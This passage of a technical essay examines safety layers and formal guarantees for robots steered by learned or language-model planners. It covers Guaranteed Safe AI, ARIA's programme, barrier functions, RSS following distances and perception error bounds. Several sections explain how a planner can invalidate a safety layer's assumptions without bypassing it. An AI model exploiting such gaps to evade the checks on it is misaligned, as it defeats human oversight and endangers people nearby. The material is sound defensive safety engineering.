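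Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, state explicitly which parts need trust. They propose that every AI system in a safety-critical role should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI system or on whether anyone can interpret it.

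Dalrymple and colleagues grade the first two components by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. The scale for world models starts with no model at all. It then rises through a trained black-box simulator and models that human experts have fully audited to models formally verified against the laws of physics. The braking robot's 0.3 m rule would come in the middle of the scale for specifications, among hand-written rules for limited properties. The top of that scale is a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context.

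Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather rely on testing. A million safe miles in a self-driving car predict the next million only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does. That may be so, but it gives no reason to think that an accurate enough model of a busy kitchen exists.

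A guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the robot takes 20 steps a second, the bound is 93 percent for an hour and 56 percent for an eight-hour shift. Engineers would still need evidence for the one-in-a-million figure.

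### What the defenders concede

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, answers Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning conservative in the sense that shields require. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact value.

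Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, as a set of possible behaviours that the verifier has to check in full. Suppose the braking robot's model lets the person walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s. The robot needs one second to stop from 2 m/s, and in that time the person can cover 1.5 m, so the robot has to brake at 2.8 m instead of 1.3 m. Nothing prevents the person from walking right up to a stationary robot, so the specification can now require only that the robot keep its distance while moving. The model is true more often, but the robot is less useful and the guarantee is weaker.

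Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor that compares what the robot observes with what the model predicts and hands control to a more cautious controller when the two diverge. A commenter on her post calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but monitoring makes sense when a guarantee is conditional, because it checks whether the condition holds while the robot runs. It helps only if the sensors can detect the mismatch in time to act.

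Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising a failure rate of zero, but the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues does not promise that. Martinez Suñe replies in a comment on Dickson's post that the specification may itself include probabilities of harm, and Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding its limit. Even that bound holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition in their definition but not in the name "guaranteed safe", so the charge of hiding the premises applies more to the name than to the paper.

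### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backs a £59 million programme based on this approach and describes it in *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's outputs.

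The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised ones, since he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann has replaced him as director.

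In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although first-round projects will run to completion. Robots in human environments remain on Ammann's list of possible applications, but the programme ends in late 2027 and so may never test the idea on a robot.

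ARIA's stated reason for the change is the pace of AI progress, not difficulty in modelling physical systems, so the change doesn't by itself show that the critics were right. But the programme has moved towards work its critics already support. Dickson recommends verifying the code of important AI systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

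In her revised plan, Ammann also accepts that trust moves. AI systems can search for proofs by any method, because a small trusted checker decides whether each proof is valid. As this search grows, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. The critics describe the same shift, but Ammann treats it as the purpose of the design.

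### Simple guards, narrow domains and false alarms

Bloomfield and Rushby consider Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. Their approach also moves trust, but to equipment that engineers already know how to assure. Their main example is automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. It needs a simple sensor, such as radar, and control laws based on the vehicle's dynamics. Engineers can assure it for a narrow operating domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

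Changing the robot's job can also make a simple guard sufficient. An unmanned aircraft that is safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to tell whether it is about to leave. A shuttle bus on an isolated track needs less sophisticated perception than one that shares the road and has to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

The drawback is crude protection. A radar-based guard may brake as hard for an empty cardboard box as for a real hazard. It may also brake when the planner was about to steer around the obstacle, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. The planner has to give up some safe manoeuvres to avoid triggering the guard. The guard also does nothing about hazards outside its domain. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely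 ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the guard is fairly accurate. Suppose a warehouse robot passes 400 objects in a shift and its guard wrongly stops it once in every 200 passes, or twice a shift. If a real hazard appears once in 100 shifts, staff will see 200 false stops for every useful one, and eventually someone will try to turn the guard off.

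Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is defence in depth, which means several layers that work in different ways. Between the planner and the emergency guard they put a safety system with its own learned perception. It might detect the cardboard box early as an unknown obstacle and change lanes before the emergency guard has to act. Nobody can strongly assure this middle layer, but the safety argument doesn't require that, because it relies on the layer only to make emergency stops rarer. Nuclear plants similarly have a limitation system that intervenes before conditions become dangerous, and an assured shutdown system in case that fails.

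Designers could also fit several emergency guards, each for a different domain, and have a selector switch between them. This should reduce false alarms, but the selector becomes part of the trusted base, because it could switch off the guard the robot needs. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the domain may be simple enough to assure, perhaps without AI.

### When moving trust is a gain

Both camps end up trusting something other than the planner, and whether this makes the robot safer depends on what that is. Moving trust helps when the new trusted part is smaller than the planner, changes less often, fails independently of it, and can be checked with better methods.

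A smaller part has fewer places for errors, and one person may be able to understand all of it. The braking robot's acceleration limit is a single line of arithmetic, while a language model has billions of weights. But the comparison has to include everything the part depends on. If a large neural network supplies the distance used in that line, engineers have to trust the network too.

Stability matters because operating experience is evidence only about the version that produced it. A fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day collects 72,000 hours of experience with each version of a planner that developers replace every 90 days, and 1.46 million hours over five years with a safety layer that nobody changes. Even that evidence can go out of date if the people around the robots start to behave differently.

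Engineers can measure brakes on a test track, calibrate a radar against known distances and prove properties of a short program, but with a learned planner they are largely limited to trying examples. Better methods of checking make each hour of testing stronger evidence. By Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, confidence from examining a design can make failure-free testing count for ten times as much.

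Independence is harder to establish. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous command in one decision out of 100, and the layer would fail to recognise a dangerous command in one decision out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If glare on a shared camera causes both, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that there is no feasible way to validate independence to the level that strong claims need, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They mention a case in which another car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving taxi, which no test set is likely to have included.

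Under Wan and colleagues' theorem, the layer's own rate of one in 1,000 is the upper limit for any planner, so designers who can accept that rate don't need independence. They need it only if they want to claim a lower rate because the planner is usually right.

An emergency brake with its own radar does well on all four conditions within its narrow domain. A guard that uses the planner's learned perception does well only in part. It can still stop a planner that has located the person correctly but proposes to drive on, which is valuable when the planner is a language model that estimates stopping distances poorly. But it gives no protection when perception misses the person, so an honest claim about the guard would cover only errors of decision.

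### Where the camps part

The remaining disagreement is about whether particular trusted parts can meet these conditions. Ammann expects engineers to find bounds for the dynamics model that are true and tight enough to be useful, while Dickson thinks the models in today's autonomous vehicles are little more than rough approximations.

They disagree more sharply about perception. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can currently give strong assurance for a learned model of the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that learning methods that track uncertainty will eventually make such models trustworthy.

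Dalrymple and colleagues also disagree with Dickson about specifications. They say writing them is routine in automated controller design but harder in open-ended settings. Dickson doubts that anyone can fully specify what counts as harm in the cases that matter most.

The last dispute is over who or what may write the trusted parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs for people to audit, and Ammann wants people and AI to develop specifications together. Bloomfield and Rushby consider language models unpredictable because they lack an explicit model of the world. If a language model writes the constraints and nobody checks them adequately, the robot's safety again depends on the kind of component the layer was meant to guard against.

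## Whether the model of the robot's motion can be trusted

The dynamics model is probably the easiest part of a safety layer's trusted base to test. Engineers can put a robot on a wet floor, brake it and measure how far it rolls. It is harder to know whether that distance will still hold where the robot next has to stop.

If the braking robot is on a wet floor again but its brakes still deliver 1.2 m/s², it needs 1.67 m to stop from 2 m/s. Its layer starts full braking only 1.3 m from the person, so the robot enters the 0.3 m margin at about 1.26 m/s and reaches the person at about 0.94 m/s. Every command before the 1.3 m mark passes the layer's check, and after that the layer brakes as hard as it can.

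### Adding a worst case to the barrier condition

Control engineers have worked on this problem for about a decade. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied what happens to a barrier function when the equations of motion are slightly wrong. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, write the true motion as the model plus an unknown remainder:

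ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + f̃(x) + g̃(x)u

Here f̃ is the error that does not depend on the command, such as the pull of an unmodelled slope. The error g̃ scales with the command, as when brakes deliver less than the controller requests. The rate of change of h then has a part the layer can compute and a part it cannot:

ḣ = [L_f h + L_g h u] + [L_f̃ h + L_g̃ h u]

The ordinary barrier condition constrains only the first bracket, so at h = 0 a negative second bracket can take the robot out of the safe set. When the robot starts full braking on the wet floor, the first bracket is zero and the second is −0.8 m/s, so h immediately begins to fall.

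The robust condition subtracts a term σ that is at least as large as the worst harm the second bracket can do:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − σ ≥ −α(h(x))

If engineers know that f̃ never exceeds some bound p and that g̃ is zero, they can use σ = ‖∇h‖p, where ‖∇h‖ measures how steeply h changes with the state. Any suitably smooth controller that satisfies the robust condition then keeps the robot in the safe set, as long as the error stays within its bound.

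For the braking robot, we can model the wet floor as a loss of up to p = 0.8 m/s² of braking. The error affects only the speed, so σ = (v/a)p, and the acceleration limit drops by 0.8 m/s² everywhere. At h = 0 the layer must therefore command 2.8 m/s² of braking, but the largest braking command the robot allows is 2 m/s², so no admissible command exists there.

The remedy is to build the barrier function from the braking that the worst permitted floor provides:

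h_wet = d − 0.3 − v²/(2 × 1.2)

At 2 m/s, this reaches zero when the robot is 1.97 m from the person. At that distance the robust condition requires a braking command of exactly 2 m/s². The robot actually slows at 1.2 m/s² or more, depending on the floor, so it stops at least 0.3 m short of the person. It has to begin full braking at 1.97 m on dry floors too, because the layer has no information about which floor the robot is on.

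### A guarantee only as good as its bound

Alan and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong bound by simulating a pendulum that a motor holds upright while an unknown sideways force of up to 2 N pushes it first one way and then the other. The pendulum stayed in its safe set with the correct bound but left it with half that bound. With twice the correct bound, it stayed inside but used a smaller part of the set.

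They also calculate how far a system can leave the safe set when engineers underestimate the error bound. With α(h) = 10h, a braking robot whose engineers ignored a 0.8 m/s² error would intrude at most 8 cm into its safety margin, provided that its brakes could respond to a command of 2.8 m/s². The calculation assumes no limit on commands, and with brakes limited to 2 m/s², the same error ends in a collision. Calculating the excursion also requires the true error bound, which the engineers lacked.

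*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that the set of permitted disturbances and the modelling assumptions together define the conditions in which the guarantee is meant to hold. The bound on disturbances is therefore part of the safety claim, even though it looks like a tuning parameter.

A fixed bound on the disturbance has to cover the worst floor, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary everywhere else. Das, Wei and Burdick (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation*, instead estimate the disturbance while the robot runs and allow for a proven limit on the estimator's error. That limit depends on further assumptions. For example, one estimator in Alan and colleagues' survey requires a bound on how sharply the disturbance varies with the state, but grip can change within the width of a wheel at the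 edge of a puddle. A robot rolling at constant speed also hardly loads its tyres, so the estimator has little evidence of how they will grip in an emergency stop.

*Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a condition that is proven robust to bounded disturbances, even if the designer does not know the bound. A reciprocal term strengthens the correction as the system nears the boundary of the safe set. But a stronger correction, such as harder braking, does not help once the tyres slip. The tests by Alan, Das, Wang and their colleagues were all simulations with disturbances the researchers chose, so they confirm the mathematics but cannot show how often an engineer's bound would be wrong on a real floor.

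### Delays, slack variables and the fallback

The barrier condition applies at every instant, but a computer checks it at intervals and holds the last command in between. With a check every 0.05 s, a robot at 2 m/s can travel 0.1 m past the braking point before the layer reacts. If the brakes take another 0.1 s to respond, it travels 0.2 m more. Allowing for both delays moves the wet-floor braking point from 1.97 to 2.27 m. The guarantee then also depends on neither delay exceeding these values, and an overloaded processor or a worn brake can lengthen them.

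Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. A person may step out of a doorway one metre ahead, or one constraint may require the robot to brake while another forbids it because a forklift is close behind. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can keep any controller within the actuators' limits by clamping its output. Clamping reduces the impossible command of 2.8 m/s² to a feasible 2 m/s², but the reduced command no longer satisfies the inequality.

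The optimisation program has no solution in such a state, and software that returns nothing is dangerous in a moving machine. Engineers therefore often add a slack variable s, which measures how far the layer may break its own rule:

choose u and s ≥ 0 to minimise ½‖u − u_plan‖² + ½λs², subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) − s

A large enough s makes any command acceptable, so the problem always has a solution. The weight λ sets the penalty for a violation. But when s is positive, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot stays in the safe set.

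This form of slack also makes safety depend on the planner again. On a dry floor, with the robot at 2 m/s and h = 0, the correct command is full braking at 2 m/s². With λ = 10, if the planner requests an acceleration of 1 m/s², the program brakes at only 1.73 m/s², even though full braking is available. If the planner requests 20 m/s², the program does not brake at all. Limiting requests to what the motors can do reduces the effect, and a larger λ reduces it further, but neither removes it. A safer design first finds the smallest violation that any available command would cause, then uses the planner's request only to choose among the commands that achieve it.

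A layer that has run out of admissible commands needs a fallback. Engineers have to show that the fallback will work from the robot's state at that moment, given the condition of its brakes and the floor. It must also end in a safe state that the robot can maintain. A wheeled robot can usually stand still, but a drone cannot hover on an empty battery, and an arm that freezes while pinning someone's hand to a table keeps the hand trapped. The fallback should not depend on the component whose failure triggered it, and it has to be ready before the planner's next command takes effect.

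Engineers can also plan for the premises to fail in stages. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) gives proof rules for a controller that runs until a stated assumption fails, when another takes over. For a car that has to pull over, it proves a strong guarantee and a weaker one. If the braking robot starts to brake 1.97 m from a person, its designers could similarly guarantee that it will stay at least 0.3 m away on any floor that provides at least 1.2 m/s² of braking, and that any collision will happen at 0.5 m/s or less on a floor that provides at least 0.96 m/s².

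### Following distance on a real road

The longest public argument about such bounds concerns cars. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017 as a formal model of safe driving. One of its rules gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_r ρ² + (v_r + a_r ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. Under the formula's assumptions, the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_f, while the rear car accelerates at a_r for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at b_r or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Like the braking robot's rule, the formula is simple physics with a few assumed numbers.

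Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined where those numbers come from. Weast worked at Intel, which funded the study and used RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, so the criticism came from people who wanted the method to succeed. They first found that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a case in which a rear car with better brakes hits the front car while both are still slowing down. They extended the formula to cover this case.

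They had more trouble with the numbers than with the formula. Overheating, a splash of water, worn tyres or a downhill slope can weaken the rear car's braking, and in a curve the tyres use some of their grip to turn, leaving less for braking. New tyres, better brakes or even a driver with strong legs can make the front car brake harder than expected. Local weather data gives average conditions, but stopping depends on the patch of road under each tyre. The front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind it, slightly to one side, is on ice.

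Koopman and colleagues calculated the required distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a half-second response time. Some of their results are below, with braking given in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Rear car brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at no more than | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 g | 1 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 1 g | 100.1 m |
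| 0.05 g | no limit | 727.2 m |

A car that always assumed the values in the last row would be safe from rear-end collisions but impractical on a motorway. Even a gap of 727 m would not cover every case. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley where the front car slides up the far side and then back into the car behind it.

Koopman and colleagues' solution is to divide the operating domain into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs (ODD stands for operational design domain). One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills. Engineers prove that the following distance is safe in the worst case within each, and the car switches between them as conditions change. It remains uncertain whether the car has selected the right one. They argue that the method does more than "just shuffling uncertainty around", because this uncertainty is easier to work with. That seems right, since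 engineers can test whether a road is icy and update their estimate with temperature readings, maps and weather reports. The estimate is still a probability, and they left the mathematics of switching to future work.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, defends the use of limited assumptions, arguing that a car that had to avoid a rear-end collision in every conceivable case would have to treat every vehicle as a racing car. RSS therefore assumes the worst "reasonable and foreseeable" behaviour, and the assumed values can differ between countries.

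Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the original RSS paper, have since adopted a similar position, although they do not address the 2019 critique by name. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers and to eliminate unreasonable risk, with the provider disclosing where reasonable risk ends. In a 2025 talk, reported by Driving Vision News in *Mobileye CEO Presentation*, Shashua gave two flat tyres at once as an example of a reasonable risk and failing to handle a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable one. Mobileye still has a goal of "zero events" for driving decisions, under assumptions that it wants regulators to help set.

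This is a fair answer for the behaviour of other drivers, because society can decide how hard a driver may reasonably expect the car in front to brake, just as it decides on speed limits. But engineers have to measure friction, slope and brake wear, because calling a bound on them reasonable does not make it more likely to be true.

### Learning the model from data

Engineers who doubt their equations for a robot's motion can use recorded motion data instead. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) do this for robots steered by a language model in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*. They first recorded 600 steps of noisy data while the robot drove in an empty environment. During operation, GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance readings and the goal, and proposes a plan of three to five steps, each specifying a forward speed and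 a turning rate.

The safety layer then computes a reachable set for each step, which should contain every state the robot could be in. It fits a linear model to the recorded data around the planned command, then enlarges the result to allow for noise, for the model's errors on the recorded points, and for the gaps between those points. If any reachable set touches an obstacle, the layer adjusts the commands in small steps that move the set away. If it can't find a safe plan in time, the robot continues with the previous safe one. Every accepted plan ends in a stop, so if the robot starts with a safe plan, it always has one to return to.

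The guarantee depends on the recorded data, although Hafez and colleagues present it as independent of a potentially inaccurate model. The noise must stay within a known bound, and the robot's motion must not change more sharply between nearby states and commands than an estimated limit. Hafez and colleagues assume that these bounds, taken from the earlier recordings, still hold in operation. Every state and command the robot uses must also lie close to a recorded one, but 600 samples spread evenly over heading, speed and turning rate would provide only about eight values of each.

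They also assume that the robot moves the same way everywhere. A wet patch breaks this assumption. The recordings from a dry floor would look as consistent as before, but the reachable sets would be too small on the wet patch, where the robot needs more room.

The experiments used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house. They also used a real JetRacer, a small model car, in a laboratory where ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The obstacles stood still. Checking a three-step plan took 0.04 s with three obstacles, and checking a ten-step plan took 0.22 s with five. The language model was slower, producing at most 1.5 plans a second. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions but don't give the number of runs. If there were only ten, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26 percent per run, at 95 percent confidence. The experiments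 show that the method runs fast enough to supervise a language model, but they don't measure how often its premises fail.

### The planner chooses where the model has to hold

The risk bound in Wan and colleagues' theorem does not depend on the planner, but only if the term η, which covers the engineers' analysis of the robot and its fallback, is valid for every planner. The planner determines where the robot goes and what it carries, and therefore which parts of the dynamics model the robot relies on.

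Suppose the braking robot weighs 40 kg and its brakes can apply 80 N, which gives the expected deceleration of 2 m/s². The planner then tells it to fetch a 20 kg crate. With the crate on board, the same force slows the robot by only 1.33 m/s², and it needs 1.5 m to stop instead of 1 m. A 5-degree downhill ramp would reduce the deceleration by a further 0.85 m/s². The planner has made the layer's predicted stopping distance too short without bypassing the layer or sending a command outside the permitted range.

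The choice of planner can also affect how often this happens. If 1 percent of a building's floor is wet and a planner spreads its routes evenly, about one stop in 100 will be on a wet floor. A new planner that takes a shortcut through the kitchen, where the floor is wet, might make half its stops there. Like Γ, the term for perception errors, an η estimated from the first planner's records would then be wrong for the second.

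The layer can prevent some of this by enforcing the operating domain as well as the distance. It can keep the robot out of the kitchen, limit its speed on ramps and stop it from lifting more than the tested load. It needs its own measurements for this, because if it relies on the planner's description of the crate as "a light box", the planner becomes part of the trusted base. Camera images are not enough either. Gao and colleagues point out that they can leave an object's mass and friction uncertain, and suggest that a small push can reveal how the object responds to force. A robot could likewise estimate its load by accelerating gently before moving at full speed.

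### Conservative bounds, monitoring and braking tests

A formal layer is easier to defend on a slow robot. As Ammann argues, a bound need not be exact, and the extra stopping distance a pessimistic one adds falls with the square of the speed. If engineers assume 0.6 m/s² of braking instead of 2, a robot at 2 m/s needs 3.33 m to stop instead of 1 m, which would make it useless in most corridors. At 0.5 m/s it needs 21 cm instead of 6. Koopman and colleagues similarly suggest that cars could start out below 20 km/h in most conditions and go faster only where engineers have validated it. Arguments about motorway following distances therefore have little bearing on a hospital trolley at walking pace or below.

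The kind of monitoring Ammann proposes can detect when a premise has become false. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of RSS, holds that once engineers have a safety proof, the remaining task is to detect during operation when the proof applies. The braking robot can compare its predicted and actual deceleration every time it slows down, and lower its speed limit if the brakes have worn. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) argues more generally that data can reduce or even eliminate uncertainty about an unknown parameter, such as a load's mass. But a robot that discovers the wet floor during an emergency stop at 1.3 m is already braking as hard as it can. It has to find out earlier, which is why Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars test their brakes from time to time by applying them briefly.

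Neither reply shows that a particular bound is true. That takes braking tests on the real machine, with the number of trials published. If deceleration never falls below 1.2 m/s² in 3,000 hard stops, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it will fall below that in fewer than about one in 1,000 future stops, provided that those stops resemble the tested ones.

The proviso about future stops is the part the planner can break, so testers should choose the worst combination of conditions that the layer permits, such as the heaviest load on the steepest ramp with wet tyres and worn brakes. Koopman and colleagues similarly propose physically testing the worst case in each micro-ODD. Testers should also report the share of decisions in which the layer used slack or its fallback, because a layer that often runs out of admissible commands has a model that doesn't fit its surroundings.

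Tests like these could settle the disagreement between Ammann and Dickson over dynamics models, though only for one robot and one operating domain at a time. Ammann is right about a given robot if a bound holds under the worst permitted conditions and the robot can still do its job, while Dickson is right if the only bound that holds makes the robot too slow or too cautious to use.

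## Whether perception can supply the state the guarantee needs

A robot with good brakes on a dry floor can still hit someone if it overestimates the distance. Suppose the braking robot's camera software reports distances that are 0.4 m too long. The safety layer starts full braking at a reported 1.3 m, when the person is really 0.9 m away. The robot needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it hits the person at about 0.63 m/s.

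This error is harder to notice than a wet floor, where the layer's value of h drops below zero as soon as braking starts. With the distance error, the reported distance and speed stay consistent with each other, and h remains at zero until the collision. At contact the reported distance is still 0.4 m, which satisfies the specification, so the layer's log contains no violation.

If engineers know that the camera never overestimates distance by more than 0.4 m, the safety layer can subtract 0.4 m from every reading. The hard part is finding an error bound that holds wherever the planner takes the robot.

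### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise this subtraction to any barrier function. Their condition, slightly condensed, is

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here x̂ is the estimated state, and ε bounds its distance from the true state. A limits how much L_f h and α(h) together can change per unit of error in the state, and B does the same for L_g h. The extra term covers the largest error ε allows, so a command that satisfies this inequality at the estimated state also satisfies the ordinary one at the true state.

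For the braking robot, suppose the speed is known exactly and only the distance is uncertain. L_f h and L_g h depend only on speed, so B is zero. With α(h) = 10h, A is 10, and the acceleration limit becomes u ≤ a(10(h − 0.4)/v − 1). This is the same as subtracting 0.4 m from the distance reading. Full braking now starts at a reported 1.7 m, and if the camera is right, the robot stops 0.7 m from the person instead of 0.3 m.

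B matters when the speed is also uncertain. The layer then can't compute exactly how much a command will change h, and the uncertainty grows with the strength of the command. If ε is too large, no command satisfies the inequality. Dean and colleagues calculate how large the error can be at each state before this happens.

The theorem needs a value of ε that is valid at every state. Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning research usually analyses the average error instead. A distance estimator with an average error of 5 cm could still be wrong by a metre for a person in a dark coat against a dark wall.

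They therefore adopt a simplified error model, in which the bound shrinks as the number N of training examples near the current state grows:

error ≤ Lγ + σ/√N

"Near" means within a distance γ, and L and σ are constants of the learning method. A hundred nearby examples reduce the second part to a tenth of σ, and a state with no nearby examples has no bound. Engineers can use this formula to decide where to collect more data. But it counts examples by the robot's state, such as its position and angle, and assumes that the state alone determines the image, so a state with a hundred nearby examples in daylight would have the same bound at night.

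Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot. The software learned to estimate the robot's position and tilt from 800 labelled images taken by a virtual camera. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the robust filter, with the assumed bound on estimation error (ε) set to 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly above that bound. The excess did no harm, but it occurred in a simulation with a fixed camera and training images spread evenly over the relevant positions and angles.

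### Computing bounds from the network itself

Small changes to an image can greatly change a neural network's output, and an attacker who knows the network can calculate changes that push its estimate in a chosen direction. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a safety layer that computes at every step how far such changes could have moved the estimate.

The layer assumes that the attacker altered each pixel by at most a known amount, so the original image must lie within a known range around the one it received. A neural network verification tool finds limits on the network's output that provably hold for every image in that range. It does this by bounding the network from above and below with linear functions, whose extremes are easy to calculate. The layer then widens these limits by the largest error the network makes on unaltered images.

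Suppose the tool finds that the braking robot's network could have reported any distance from 1.5 to 2.0 m, and that its error on unaltered images is at most 0.1 m. The true distance is then between 1.4 and 2.1 m, so the layer must choose a command that is safe at 1.4 m.

GUARDIAN makes this choice with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbances. Before operation, a computer calculates a value function V by working backwards over a grid of states. V is non-negative wherever some choice of commands can keep the system safe. It serves the same purpose as h, but nobody has to guess its formula. The layer passes the planner's command if V would stay non-negative from every state in the computed range. Otherwise, it issues the command with the best worst-case outcome.

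Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. The network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from images of only 8 by 16 pixels. An attack that changed each pixel value by up to 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but with GUARDIAN the aircraft stayed on it. The calculation took about 0.03 s per step, well within the 0.1 s between commands. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories compatible with the same altered images, and all remained safe.

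For about 3 m of that taxi run, the range of possible positions extended past the edge of the safe set. The layer commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which moved the aircraft away from the edge from every position in the range. The safety proof depends on there being a direction that works for every possible position. A robot in a narrow corridor might not have one, because if it could be close to either wall, steering away from one wall brings it closer to the other.

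In another simulation, a vehicle in a 10 m square estimated its position from its measured distances to four landmarks, while an attacker altered each measurement by up to 0.05. A filter that treated the position estimate as correct let some trajectories leave the square, but GUARDIAN kept every trajectory inside. When most of the landmarks lay along a diagonal, the attack caused larger errors in some places, and GUARDIAN was more conservative there because its computed ranges widened.

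Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with measurement-robust barrier functions on a one-dimensional system. With measurement noise of up to 0.1, both methods kept the system safe, but GUARDIAN interfered less. When they doubled the noise, the barrier method's optimisation problem sometimes had no solution, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe. They chose a system for which they could prove that GUARDIAN's assumptions held, and the barrier method was not designed for attacks.

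GUARDIAN's guarantee covers any change within the pixel limit, whether an attacker or random noise caused it. It doesn't cover low sun that whites out part of an image or a sticker on the lens, since both would far exceed a limit of 0.021. The guarantee also assumes a known error on unaltered images, which Rober and colleagues expect engineers to establish by calibration after training. They acknowledge that the grid calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method does not yet suit a robot with many joints.

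### Conformal error bounds

Engineers can calibrate a perception system without examining its network by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. For a 99 percent bound, they might measure the true distance in 999 test scenes, rank the network's errors from smallest to largest, and take the 990th. If that error is 0.25 m, the error in a new scene will be at most 0.25 m with probability at least 99 percent.

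This works for any network and any distribution of errors, as long as the new scene comes from the same source as the test scenes. More precisely, the scenes must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The 99 percent is an average over all scenes, so the bound may hold almost always in bright corridors and fail often in dark ones.

The risk bound of Wan and colleagues holds only if the estimate is right at every reading in a run. Engineers can get a bound that covers a whole run by treating each run as one example and ranking the runs by their largest error. This works only if the runs come from the same distribution, and a new planner changes that distribution, just as it can change how often the braking robot stops on a wet floor.

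Suppose the planner used for calibration has the robot spend 2 percent of its time in a dim loading bay. The error exceeds 0.25 m in 40 percent of the scenes there and in 0.2 percent of scenes elsewhere, which gives the intended 1 percent overall. If a new planner has the robot spend half its time in the loading bay, the error will exceed the bound in 20 percent of scenes. Even a change to the safety layer can have this effect, because a layer that stops the robot more often changes what the camera sees.

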